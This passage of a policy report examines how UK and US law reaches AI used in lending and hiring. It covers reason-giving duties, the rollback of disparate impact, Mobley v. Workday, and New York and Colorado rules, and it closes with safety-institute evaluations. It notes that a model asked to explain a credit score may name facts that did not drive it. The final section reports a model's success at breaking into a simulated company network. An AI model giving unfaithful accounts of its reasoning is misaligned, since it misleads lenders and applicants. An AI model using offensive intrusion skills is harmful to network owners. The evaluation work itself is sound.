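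The FCA's advice on suppliers would matter most to the bank. It recommends that firms consider negotiating a right to notice when a supplier changes its model. Without notice, the bank might not know that the developer had released a new version that scored the same applicant 62 instead of 40, although neither her finances nor the bank's policy had changed. But the bank's contract is with the vendor, which can warn the bank only if the developer warns the vendor.

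It is unclear how strictly the FCA will enforce its rules when AI is involved. GLACIS quotes it as saying it will "intervene in cases of egregious failures that are not dealt with", which sounds like a high threshold for action. The FCA could also use its powers against less serious failures.

### The American duty to give reasons

The main American law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age and marital status. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, called Regulation B, and supervises the largest banks. Other federal agencies cover smaller banks and most other lenders. An applicant who is refused credit can also sue.

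Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. In its official interpretation, the CFPB requires the lender to give her the specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide by the trade body America's Credit Unions for its members, explains that the lender must disclose the principal reasons. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the lender can cite "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short.

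The bank only needs to know which facts lowered the applicant's score, so it can meet this duty without a theory of how the model works.

The reasons a lender gives must still be accurate. The CFPB provides sample notices with a checklist of common reasons, but ticking the closest one does not satisfy the rule if the lender actually used a different factor. The regulation's appendix, reproduced by CustomsMobile, gives the example of a lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies. If that lender gave only a general reason about credit references, the applicant would not learn that it ignores references from finance companies.

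In 2022 the CFPB published a circular applying these rules to complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, a lender can't excuse a breach by saying its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the sample forms. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. They were among 67 documents withdrawn in a single notice, CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which cited a general policy against issuing guidance and did not dispute the documents' content. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's warning about opaque models but did not change lenders' duty under Regulation B.

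### Getting reasons out of an opaque model

With a traditional scorecard, a lender can find the reasons for a denial by simple arithmetic. One method the CFPB accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

A frontier model has no such list of points. The bank could ask it to explain the score, and it would produce a fluent answer, but the facts it named might not be those that lowered the score. A better method is to change the application and see what happens. Suppose the vendor resubmits the application with and without the missed payment and the career gap, leaving everything else the same:

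| Missed payment | Two-year career gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 |
| Yes | No | 44 |
| No | Yes | 46 |
| No | No | 64 |

Taking out the career gap adds only 4 points and taking out the missed payment adds 6, but taking out both adds 24. Either bad sign alone lowers the score a lot, and a second lowers it much less, so each partly hides the effect of the other. If the bank ignored any fact worth less than 5 points, it would leave the career gap off the notice.

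One solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the things that jointly produced it. It averages the effect of each fact over every order in which the facts could be added:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of $n$ facts under test, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out fact $i$, $v(S)$ is the number of points lost when the application contains only the facts in $S$, and $\phi_i$ is the share of the loss assigned to fact $i$. The career gap lowers the score by 18 points, from 64 to 46, when it is added first and by 4 when it is added after the missed payment, an average of 11. The missed payment lowers the score by 20 points when it is added first and by 6 when it is added second, an average of 13. The two averages add up to the full 24-point loss, and the bank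 should give both facts as reasons.

This is much harder in practice. Thirty facts would produce more than a billion combinations, so the vendor would have to estimate the values from a sample. It would also have to decide what to replace the gap with. Two years in a well-paid job might raise the score more than two years in a badly paid one, so the share assigned to the gap would depend on that choice. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the vendor would need to repeat each test and record which version of the model it used.

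Free text can also make the bank's stated reason false. Suppose an applicant wrote a paragraph to explain a missed payment, and the model lowered her score because of her spelling. The bank might give "missed payment" as the reason and never find out that it was wrong. It would be safer not to send the paragraph to the model, although a good explanation might have helped her.

An accurate notice could also alert her to possible discrimination. If it lists "gap in employment", she learns that the bank penalises such gaps, which are more common among women.

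### Whether an unintended effect is unlawful

Until July 2026, a loan applicant could challenge a bank under Regulation B's "effects test", which made unjustified disparate impact unlawful. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a lender could defend a practice by showing a legitimate business need. As under Title VII, the lender could still lose if a less harmful practice would have met that need.

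The CFPB proposed to abolish the disparate-impact test in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The final rule appeared on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that ECOA "does not recognize disparate-impact liability". The change had little immediate effect on the CFPB's own work because the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes.

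Intentional discrimination is still illegal, including through a proxy. If the bank had penalised career gaps because it wanted fewer female borrowers, it would have broken the law. But the model may have learned the pattern from its training data without anyone at the developer, the vendor or the bank intending it. In that case the applicant probably has no claim that the CFPB would accept.

The car loan applicant might have a disparate impact claim under state law, since some states have their own rules against it. The federal Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, so it can't help her. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) points out that the new rule changes neither the state rules nor the Fair Housing Act.

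The legal dispute is over whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. The statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed traits, and the CFPB argues that the statute lacks the language about effects found in other laws that allow such claims. The National Association of Consumer Advocates replies in its *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that "on the basis of" is enough to allow them. Opponents of the CFPB's reading also rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision, which allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*).

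The comparison is imperfect because the court relied partly on the Fair Housing Act's words forbidding sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and ECOA has no such phrase. The opponents' historical evidence is better. When Congress expanded ECOA in 1976, a Senate committee report cited the Supreme Court's disparate-impact cases on employment as a guide, and Regulation B then included the effects test for decades. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the question to reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

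People also disagree about whether the effects test is good policy. The trade body America's Credit Unions welcomes the change in *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* because it expects the change to reduce uncertainty and avoid discouraging innovative, inclusive credit programmes. A lender can fail an effects test by accident. For example, a lender that uses a new kind of data to approve people with no credit history may help many of them and still produce a disparity that it has to defend in court.

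The National Association of Consumer Advocates argues that the CFPB could not give one concrete example of the harm it wanted to prevent, and that disparate-impact analysis had led lenders to adopt fairer practices. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) quotes a consumer advocate who warns of discrimination "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products".

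Opponents seem to have the stronger policy argument on AI. A ban limited to intentional discrimination misses much of what can go wrong, because intent is hard to prove when nobody chose the pattern the model follows. The lenders' worry about uncertainty is reasonable, but the old test let them keep a practice they could justify. It also gave them a reason to look for disparities. Some will presumably keep looking because of state law, but a lender that wants to save money now has less reason to.

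Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Two of the four, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis and so have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

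The rule applies in the meantime. Even if a court later strikes it down, ECOA protects lenders from liability for what they did in good faith conformity with it. The applicant could therefore recover nothing for being refused credit, even if the CFPB was wrong about the law.

### Checking the model before it makes decisions

Bank supervisors are also supposed to catch bad models before banks use them to refuse loans. Under their approach, called model risk management, a bank keeps a list of its models, has people who didn't build them test whether they work, and monitors the results. American supervisors set this out in 2011 in guidance that wasn't legally binding, though examiners could criticise banks that ignored it.

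The Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank supervisors replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three supervisors, announced that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

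The guidance excludes generative AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes, although it covers other kinds of AI. It therefore applies to a traditional scorecard but probably not to the frontier model in the loan product, which is much harder to check. The vendor's formula for turning the model's output into a score might still count as an ordinary model. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about AI model risk, according to Leung's *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (2026). Until they issue more guidance, supervisors can use their general powers over unsafe banking, but the bank has no detailed official advice on the riskiest part of its system.

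In Britain, Addleshaw Goddard lists the PRA's main statement on model risk, from 2023, among the documents that apply to banks' use of AI. Mills doubts that traditional validation at a single point in time is enough for general-purpose models. He wants firms to keep testing the models while they are in use, and he wants the FCA and PRA to support better methods.

### Who brings cases

The best-known federal settlements over lending discrimination are about where banks chose to do business. WTOP News' *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections* (2026) gives two examples, neither of which was about an AI model. In 2023, City National Bank in Los Angeles agreed to pay more than $31 million after the Justice Department accused it of refusing to underwrite mortgages in mostly Black and Latino communities. In 2016, BancorpSouth in Mississippi paid $10.6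 million over alleged deliberate discrimination.

A state brought the clearest case on automated underwriting. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. She alleged that its model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. Until 2023, Earnest had also automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card. According to the attorney general, the company had not tested its models for disparate impact and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. Earnest also agreed to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models.

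The college default rate resembles the career gap in the example. It doesn't mention race and may help predict whether a borrower will repay, but it also counts other students' defaults against the applicant. An investigator could find the variable and measure its effect using the company's records, which a refused student could not have seen.

The federal government has many of the same powers but is using them less, and it tried to cut off the CFPB's funding. In September 2026 a judge ruled that the attempt was unlawful and unconstitutional, and two other judges have made similar decisions (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). The rulings protect the agency's funding but don't require it to investigate lenders' algorithms.

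The CFPB is also collecting less of the data that would show where to investigate. On 1 May 2026 it cut back its rule on small-business lending, removing the requirement to report loan prices and reasons for refusal. For most consumer loans other than mortgages, Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about applicants' race, so analysts usually have to estimate it from names and addresses.

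States can fill part of the gap. They can enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did, and the main federal consumer-finance law. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew a document that set out the states' authority to enforce the federal law, but they still have that authority because it comes from the statute. A loan refusal that would lead to an investigation in one state may never lead to one in a state with weaker laws or a less interested attorney general.

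## How existing law reaches AI in hiring

Unlike banks, which need permission to lend, employers need no licence to hire, and usually no official looks at how they choose staff. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on complaints, lawsuits, and a few public bodies that cover equality or data protection across the whole economy. In lending, by contrast, supervisors can examine a bank's loan software before any customer complains.

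Suppose the woman who wanted the car loan also applies for a job at Employer B, which has 200 applicants and interviews the 32 whom the CV product scores highest. The product lowers her score for the two years she spent raising a child, and she ranks 90th. She gets a short rejection email that doesn't tell her that software ranked her, that the career gap counted against her, or that the employer picked 20 men and 12 women to interview. She would need at least some of this information to win a discrimination case, but she may have to start the case before she can get it.

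American government contractors used to be an exception, because a Labor Department office could review their hiring for race and sex discrimination without waiting for a complaint. President Trump revoked the order authorizing those reviews in January 2025, and the department's repeal of the regulations took effect on 26 October 2026, according to the National Law Review.

### American law and screening software

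Federal discrimination law applies to how an employer selects people, whether a manager or a computer does the sorting, and has no special category for hiring software. Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability.

These laws still apply to employers who buy the software from someone else. Mondaq's *EEOC Releases New AI Guidance For Employers* summarises May 2023 guidance from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. The EEOC told employers that they were responsible for any adverse impact of a vendor's tool and could not rely on the vendor's own studies of its fairness.

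Before suing under these statutes, an applicant has to file a charge with the EEOC. The agency can investigate, try to arrange a settlement, sue the employer itself, or close the file and leave the applicant to sue. It receives an average of more than 80,000 charges a year. The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 lawsuits that the agency filed over substantive issues in the year to September 2026, or roughly one for every 800 charges. Nearly everyone else who wants to go to court has to find a lawyer.

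An investigation can still help an applicant when the EEOC doesn't sue, because the agency can compel an employer to hand over information early in the process, which private lawyers can't do (Carrier Management, 2025).

Occasionally an applicant finds the evidence without help. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had applied twice with the same details but different dates of birth, and only the application with the more recent date got an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. The woman in the example could try resubmitting her CV without the career gap, but the result would be much harder to interpret because her rank would also depend on who else had applied.

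### What the EEOC does now

The EEOC has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. In September 2025 it ordered its field offices to close all investigations of such charges by the end of the month, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It also eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists, who would have analysed the results of hiring tools. Its AI guidance disappeared from its website, and the National Law Review found a landing page with broken links where some of it had been.

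The EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), which its chair, Andrea Lucas, signed on 4 June, formalized the policy. Under the plan, the agency "will not commence, develop, or continue to pursue litigation advancing disparate impact claims", and will keep disparate impact theory out of its investigations as far as possible.

The plan's two reasons are that the agency has limited resources and that it considers intentional discrimination inherently more egregious. Many people would share that moral judgement. The resource argument is less convincing for hiring software, because one biased product can affect far more people than one biased manager, and an agency short of investigators might well want to start with the cases that cover the most applicants. Chai Feldblum, a former EEOC commissioner, told Carrier Management that the decision to close these charges could affect thousands of people.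 The plan also commits the EEOC to advancing the administration's policy objectives, so the choice was probably not just about resources.

Five days later the Justice Department gave the EEOC a legal argument for going further. In an opinion of 9 June, its Office of Legal Counsel (2026) argued that an employer need only show that a practice "rationally serves a valid business purpose". The Office would presume that common selection procedures, such as aptitude tests, are related to the job. Under the usual reading of Title VII, Employer A in the earlier example could lose because it had no evidence that the CV score predicted anything. Under the Office's reading, a rejected applicant would have to show that the ranking was irrational or arbitrary, which is very hard when a CV product at least takes people's qualifications into account.

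The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts. It also doesn't cover age discrimination, as Mondaq's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Title VII Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* notes.

The EEOC is also moving to abolish the yearly reports in which larger private employers count their staff by race, sex and type of job. It sent the White House a final rule to do so on 9 November 2026. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) gives the agency's estimate that the reports cost employers about $273 million a year. They cover staff rather than applicants, so they can't show whom a CV-screening product rejected. But they can help identify an employer with hardly any women in a job that many women do.

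The EEOC can still act on intentional discrimination, for example if the CV vendor instructed the model to prefer men. If the model learned that preference from its training data, the agency leaves enforcement to private claimants and the states.

Even before these changes, EEOC lawsuits over AI posed little threat to employers. Seyfarth notes that the agency had never itself sued an employer over its use of AI. The iTutorGroup case doesn't count because the software followed a simple age rule. The agency did file a brief supporting a private claimant in the case that has since become the main test of the law.

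### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree and a history of anxiety and depression. After losing his IT job in about 2017, he applied for more than 100 others at employers that used Workday's software to manage job applications, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, and he concluded that no person had read his application, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*.

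In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, which made sense because no single employer's records could show a pattern across 100 employers. Workday processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, although not all of its clients use the AI features.

The federal statutes regulate employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that it wasn't an employment agency but let the case continue on the theory that it could be liable as an agent of employers, because the statutes define an employer to include its agents. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday a task they would traditionally do themselves, deciding which applicants to reject and which to put forward.

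On this reasoning, a company that sells spreadsheets wouldn't be liable for what a recruiter does with them, because the recruiter hasn't delegated any judgement to the spreadsheet. The CV vendor in the running example looks much more like Workday. This argument probably doesn't apply to the developer of the frontier model, since the employer delegated its screening to the vendor and the developer may not know the product exists.

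Dorrian reports in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* that Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The case is therefore mainly about disparate impact, which the EEOC no longer pursues.

On 16 May 2025 the judge preliminarily certified a nationwide group for the age claim, so that other rejected applicants aged 40 and over could be told about the case and join it. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reported that the group could include millions of people. More than 15,000 people have joined.

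Workday then argued that the ADEA doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have held the same, HR Dive reports, but their decisions don't bind a court in California, where a judge had reached the opposite conclusion in 2017. Lin refused to dismiss the age claim. If a higher court agrees with Workday, the largest part of the case could end without a ruling on whether the software was biased.

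On 22 June 2026 Lin rejected most of another attempt by Workday to have the case dismissed. She allowed claims under California's discrimination law on behalf of applicants in other states, because Workday is based in California (Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026)). She also allowed a claim that the software uses "proxy indicators", including gaps in employment, that could count against people with disabilities or illnesses. The woman in the example faces the same kind of penalty, though her objection would be about sex. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

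Workday denies all the claims in the suit. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said the company's tools don't make hiring decisions, look only at job qualifications, and go through rigorous testing for harm to protected groups.

ITPro reported the June ruling as the go-ahead for a class action, but Lin has yet to decide whether the other claims can proceed as one. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to refuse, and to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that:

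- The lawsuit challenges three features, which two different companies built and trained on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined, there is no evidence that the AI features scored them at all.
- The claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others handed over does not include it.
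- Applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

The last point is weak evidence either way, since most job applications fail at every employer. The first is more serious. Workday argues, as do governments that regulate AI at the point of use, that circumstances matter, so a court would have to look at each job separately. Workday may be right about the law, but very few people will sue over one lost job. The missing age data could hurt the claimants even more, because it is very difficult to show that the software disadvantaged older applicants if nobody recorded applicants' ages.

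Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### New York City's bias audits

Mobley's lawyers have spent years trying to get data. New York City tried to make employers publish it. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, works in four steps:

1. The employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.
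2. An independent auditor tests the tool no more than a year before the employer uses it. The auditor calculates a success rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, and divides it by the rate of the most successful group.
3. The employer publishes a summary of the results on its website.
4. The employer notifies candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool.

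The audit has no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although doing so would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under Title VII. The audit also leaves out age and disability, so it would not have covered two of Mobley's main complaints.

When a tool gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for everyone, so the audited ratio can differ from the ratio among the people an employer selects. Employer A's low cut-off let through 60 men and 54 women, so the top 100 of the same 200 applicants would include about 53 men and 47 women, a ratio of 0.89. Employer B interviews only the top 32, and its real ratio is 0.60, but it could honestly publish the 0.89. The city also lets employers rely on data pooled from several companies in some circumstances, which can hide problems in particular jobs, as with pymetrics.

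Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't apply because their recruiters' judgement counted for more than the tool's score. An outsider can't tell these cases from violations, and the paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

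The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

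It is not surprising that there were only two complaints, since the woman in the example can't complain about a missing audit of a tool she has never heard of. The fines are also small, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, so an employer with a bad ratio may prefer to risk the fine.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 and then repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law on 14 May 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027. It covers both lending and hiring and, unusually, gives borrowers and job applicants similar rights.

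Colorado's new AI law is weaker in an important respect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements the legislature dropped, including reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and a yearly impact assessment. The remaining duties are mostly to disclose information.

If Employer B were in Denver, it would have to give notice that it uses the CV product, though a prominent public one would be enough. Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, it would have to describe the decision and the product's role in plain language. She could then ask for the product's name, its version number, the company behind it, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. She could also correct factual mistakes and ask for a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision.

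These rights have limits. She can correct the length of her career gap if it's wrong, but she can't demand that the employer correct the score. The employer has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". With 168 rejected applicants, it might well say that reviewing them all would cost too much. Rules that the attorney general's department adopted on 19 November require a company that refuses on those grounds to support its refusal with specific evidence (National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*).

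The statute doesn't clearly require the employer to give reasons. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*, an October draft of the rules required a rejection notice to include the principal reasons for the outcome and any score the employer used. That would bring hiring close to the federal rules on credit.

Colorado's law avoids the biggest loophole in New York's. It covers a tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even when a person makes the final choice. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives an example very like Employer B, in which a manager looks at an AI ranking of several hundred applicants and interviews mainly those at the top. The law may well cover that ranking.

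The law also applies to the CV vendor, as a "developer." The vendor must explain the product's intended uses and known limitations to the employer, describe the types of training data as far as it knows them, and give notice of significant updates. In Britain, the FCA only recommends that a bank consider negotiating for such notice. The company that trained the frontier model is probably exempt from the hiring law unless it markets the model for these decisions or knows that the vendor has built it into the product. The vendor may therefore have to notify the employer of a change even though nobody has to notify the vendor.

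Colorado's law voids contract clauses in which a vendor or employer agrees to cover the other party's liability for that party's own discriminatory use of these tools (Holland & Knight, 2026). It also sets out how courts should divide fault between the two when someone sues under the state's discrimination law. But it creates no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules (National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*).

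Colorado's attorney general may have to wait to enforce the law because the AI developer xAI has challenged it in federal court. xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Employers must still comply from 1 January.

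### California and other states

California has two sets of rules. The first, from its Civil Rights Council, took effect on 1 October 2025 and applies the state's ordinary discrimination law to AI. An employer must keep the data from its automated hiring tools for four years, and a court may consider whether the employer tested the tools for bias. The Council's rules also count a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, which supports the theory in Mobley's case.

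The second set comes from California's privacy law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives people notice of automated decisions, access to information about them and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. But the rules apply only when a tool replaces or nearly replaces human judgement, a much higher threshold than Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that many systems will also fall outside the rules because the privacy law covers only certain businesses. The rules would probably cover Employer B if it is big enough, since no one reads the CVs it rejects.

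Other states have focused on disparate impact. Illinois now prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and New Jersey has disparate-impact rules that specifically address automated hiring tools. Fourteen state attorneys general have issued joint guidance affirming that they can still enforce disparate-impact law. A national employer therefore can't ignore disparate impact just because the EEOC does, but an applicant in a state without such laws can only sue under Title VII, if she can find a lawyer to take her case.

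### Britain: a tribunal and two regulators

In Britain the rejected applicant would go to an employment tribunal. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination in the arrangements an employer makes for choosing staff, which include the CV product. She must first contact Acas, the public conciliation service, and she has only months to claim. Filing is free and compensation for discrimination is uncapped, but the tribunal can't make the employer hire her.

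To help claimants with evidence, the law requires an employer to show that it didn't discriminate once the claimant has proved facts from which the tribunal could infer discrimination. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Royal Mail v Efobi* illustrates how difficult it is to prove those facts. Efobi, a Black postman, had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs at Royal Mail. He had no evidence about the race of the people who got them, and Royal Mail didn't call the managers who had rejected him as witnesses. The court held that the tribunal didn't have to draw an inference against the company from the managers' absence, and he lost.

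A woman rejected by hiring software can use data-protection law to request her personal data, which should include her score, and the employer normally has a month to reply. If no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, she has the same safeguards as the borrower. But these rights don't give her the other applicants' scores, which she needs to show that the software disadvantages women.

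The Equality and Human Rights Commission can demand documents during an inquiry into a whole industry, or investigate an employer it suspects of breaking the law. It can also help pay for people's cases. It helped fund the case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who lost access to his Uber Eats account after facial-recognition checks failed to match him to his photographs. Uber settled in 2024. That was a good use of the power, but the settlement set no precedent, and the commission can support only a handful of such cases.

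The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, has come closest to inspecting hiring software before anyone complains. Between August 2023 and May 2024 it audited companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools, with their agreement. Its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), describes tools that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred candidates' sex or ethnicity from their names, often without the candidates' knowledge. Some collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely to build large databases of potential candidates.

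Some companies had made these guesses to check their products for bias, but the ICO found that the guesses weren't accurate enough for that purpose. A vendor that can't guess has to ask candidates, and many will decline to answer. Even so, accurate data on half of the applicants is better than wrong data on all of them, provided that those who answer are reasonably representative of all applicants.

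The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. This was probably more useful than a few fines, since one improved product can help applicants at hundreds of employers. But the ICO was auditing compliance with data-protection law, and a CV product could handle everyone's data lawfully and still penalise career gaps for no good reason. In June 2025 the ICO announced it would also scrutinise automated decisions by major employers and recruitment platforms.

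### Hiring compared with lending

| | Lending | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect before harm occurs | UK: the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority. US: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and bank supervisors | UK: the ICO, on data protection, and the equality commission through an inquiry. US: no federal body routinely; New York City requires private audits |
| Who must explain a decision | UK: the lender, if the decision was automated. US: the lender, with specific reasons | UK: the employer, if the decision was automated. US: no general federal duty; Colorado employers from January 2027 |
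| Who can order redress | UK: the Financial Ombudsman Service or a court. US: a court | UK: an employment tribunal. US: a court |

The widest gap is in inspection. The FCA can require the bank to explain how its loan product treats career gaps, but Employer B could use a product with the same fault for years without any official asking about it. Existing regulators mostly can't see how AI is used in hiring, although the case for leaving AI to them assumes that they can.

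American lenders also have to explain their decisions to applicants in a way that employers don't. Some lawyers are trying to apply the rules on credit to hiring. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, another vendor of AI hiring tools, in California. They argue that its assessments of candidates are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that covers credit files and background checks. If they win, an employer would have to give an applicant a copy of such an assessment before using it to reject them, and the applicant could dispute mistakes in it.

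In Britain, a borrower can seek redress more easily than a job applicant. The ombudsman looks into the borrower's complaint and can ask the bank for evidence, while the applicant has to build her own case, often against an employer with lawyers.

American job applicants have one advantage over borrowers, because Congress wrote disparate impact explicitly into Title VII in 1991 but has never done so for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A woman who is refused both a loan and a job because of the same career gap may therefore have a federal claim against the employer but none against the bank that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would recognise. If she wins a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, she can get back pay and an order to hire her, but no damages for distress.

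## What safety institutes test and what reaches the regulators

Regulators and tribunals usually examine an AI system after a bank or employer has started making decisions with it. Safety institutes can examine the underlying model much earlier, sometimes before the developer has finished it. In principle, they could warn regulators about a fault before it affects any borrower or job applicant.

### How an evaluation works

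An evaluation of a closed model, meaning one that only its developer can run, starts with a voluntary agreement. According to its blog, AISI has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and also works with Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a September 2025 account in which Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, versions that the public couldn't use, and internal security information.

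The institutes don't need an agreement to test an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the model itself for anyone to download. CAISSI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers in this way, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains. (CAISSI published under its old name, CAISI, until the autumn.)

In April 2026 AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

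The second test is closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview got ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). It took over the whole network three times and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

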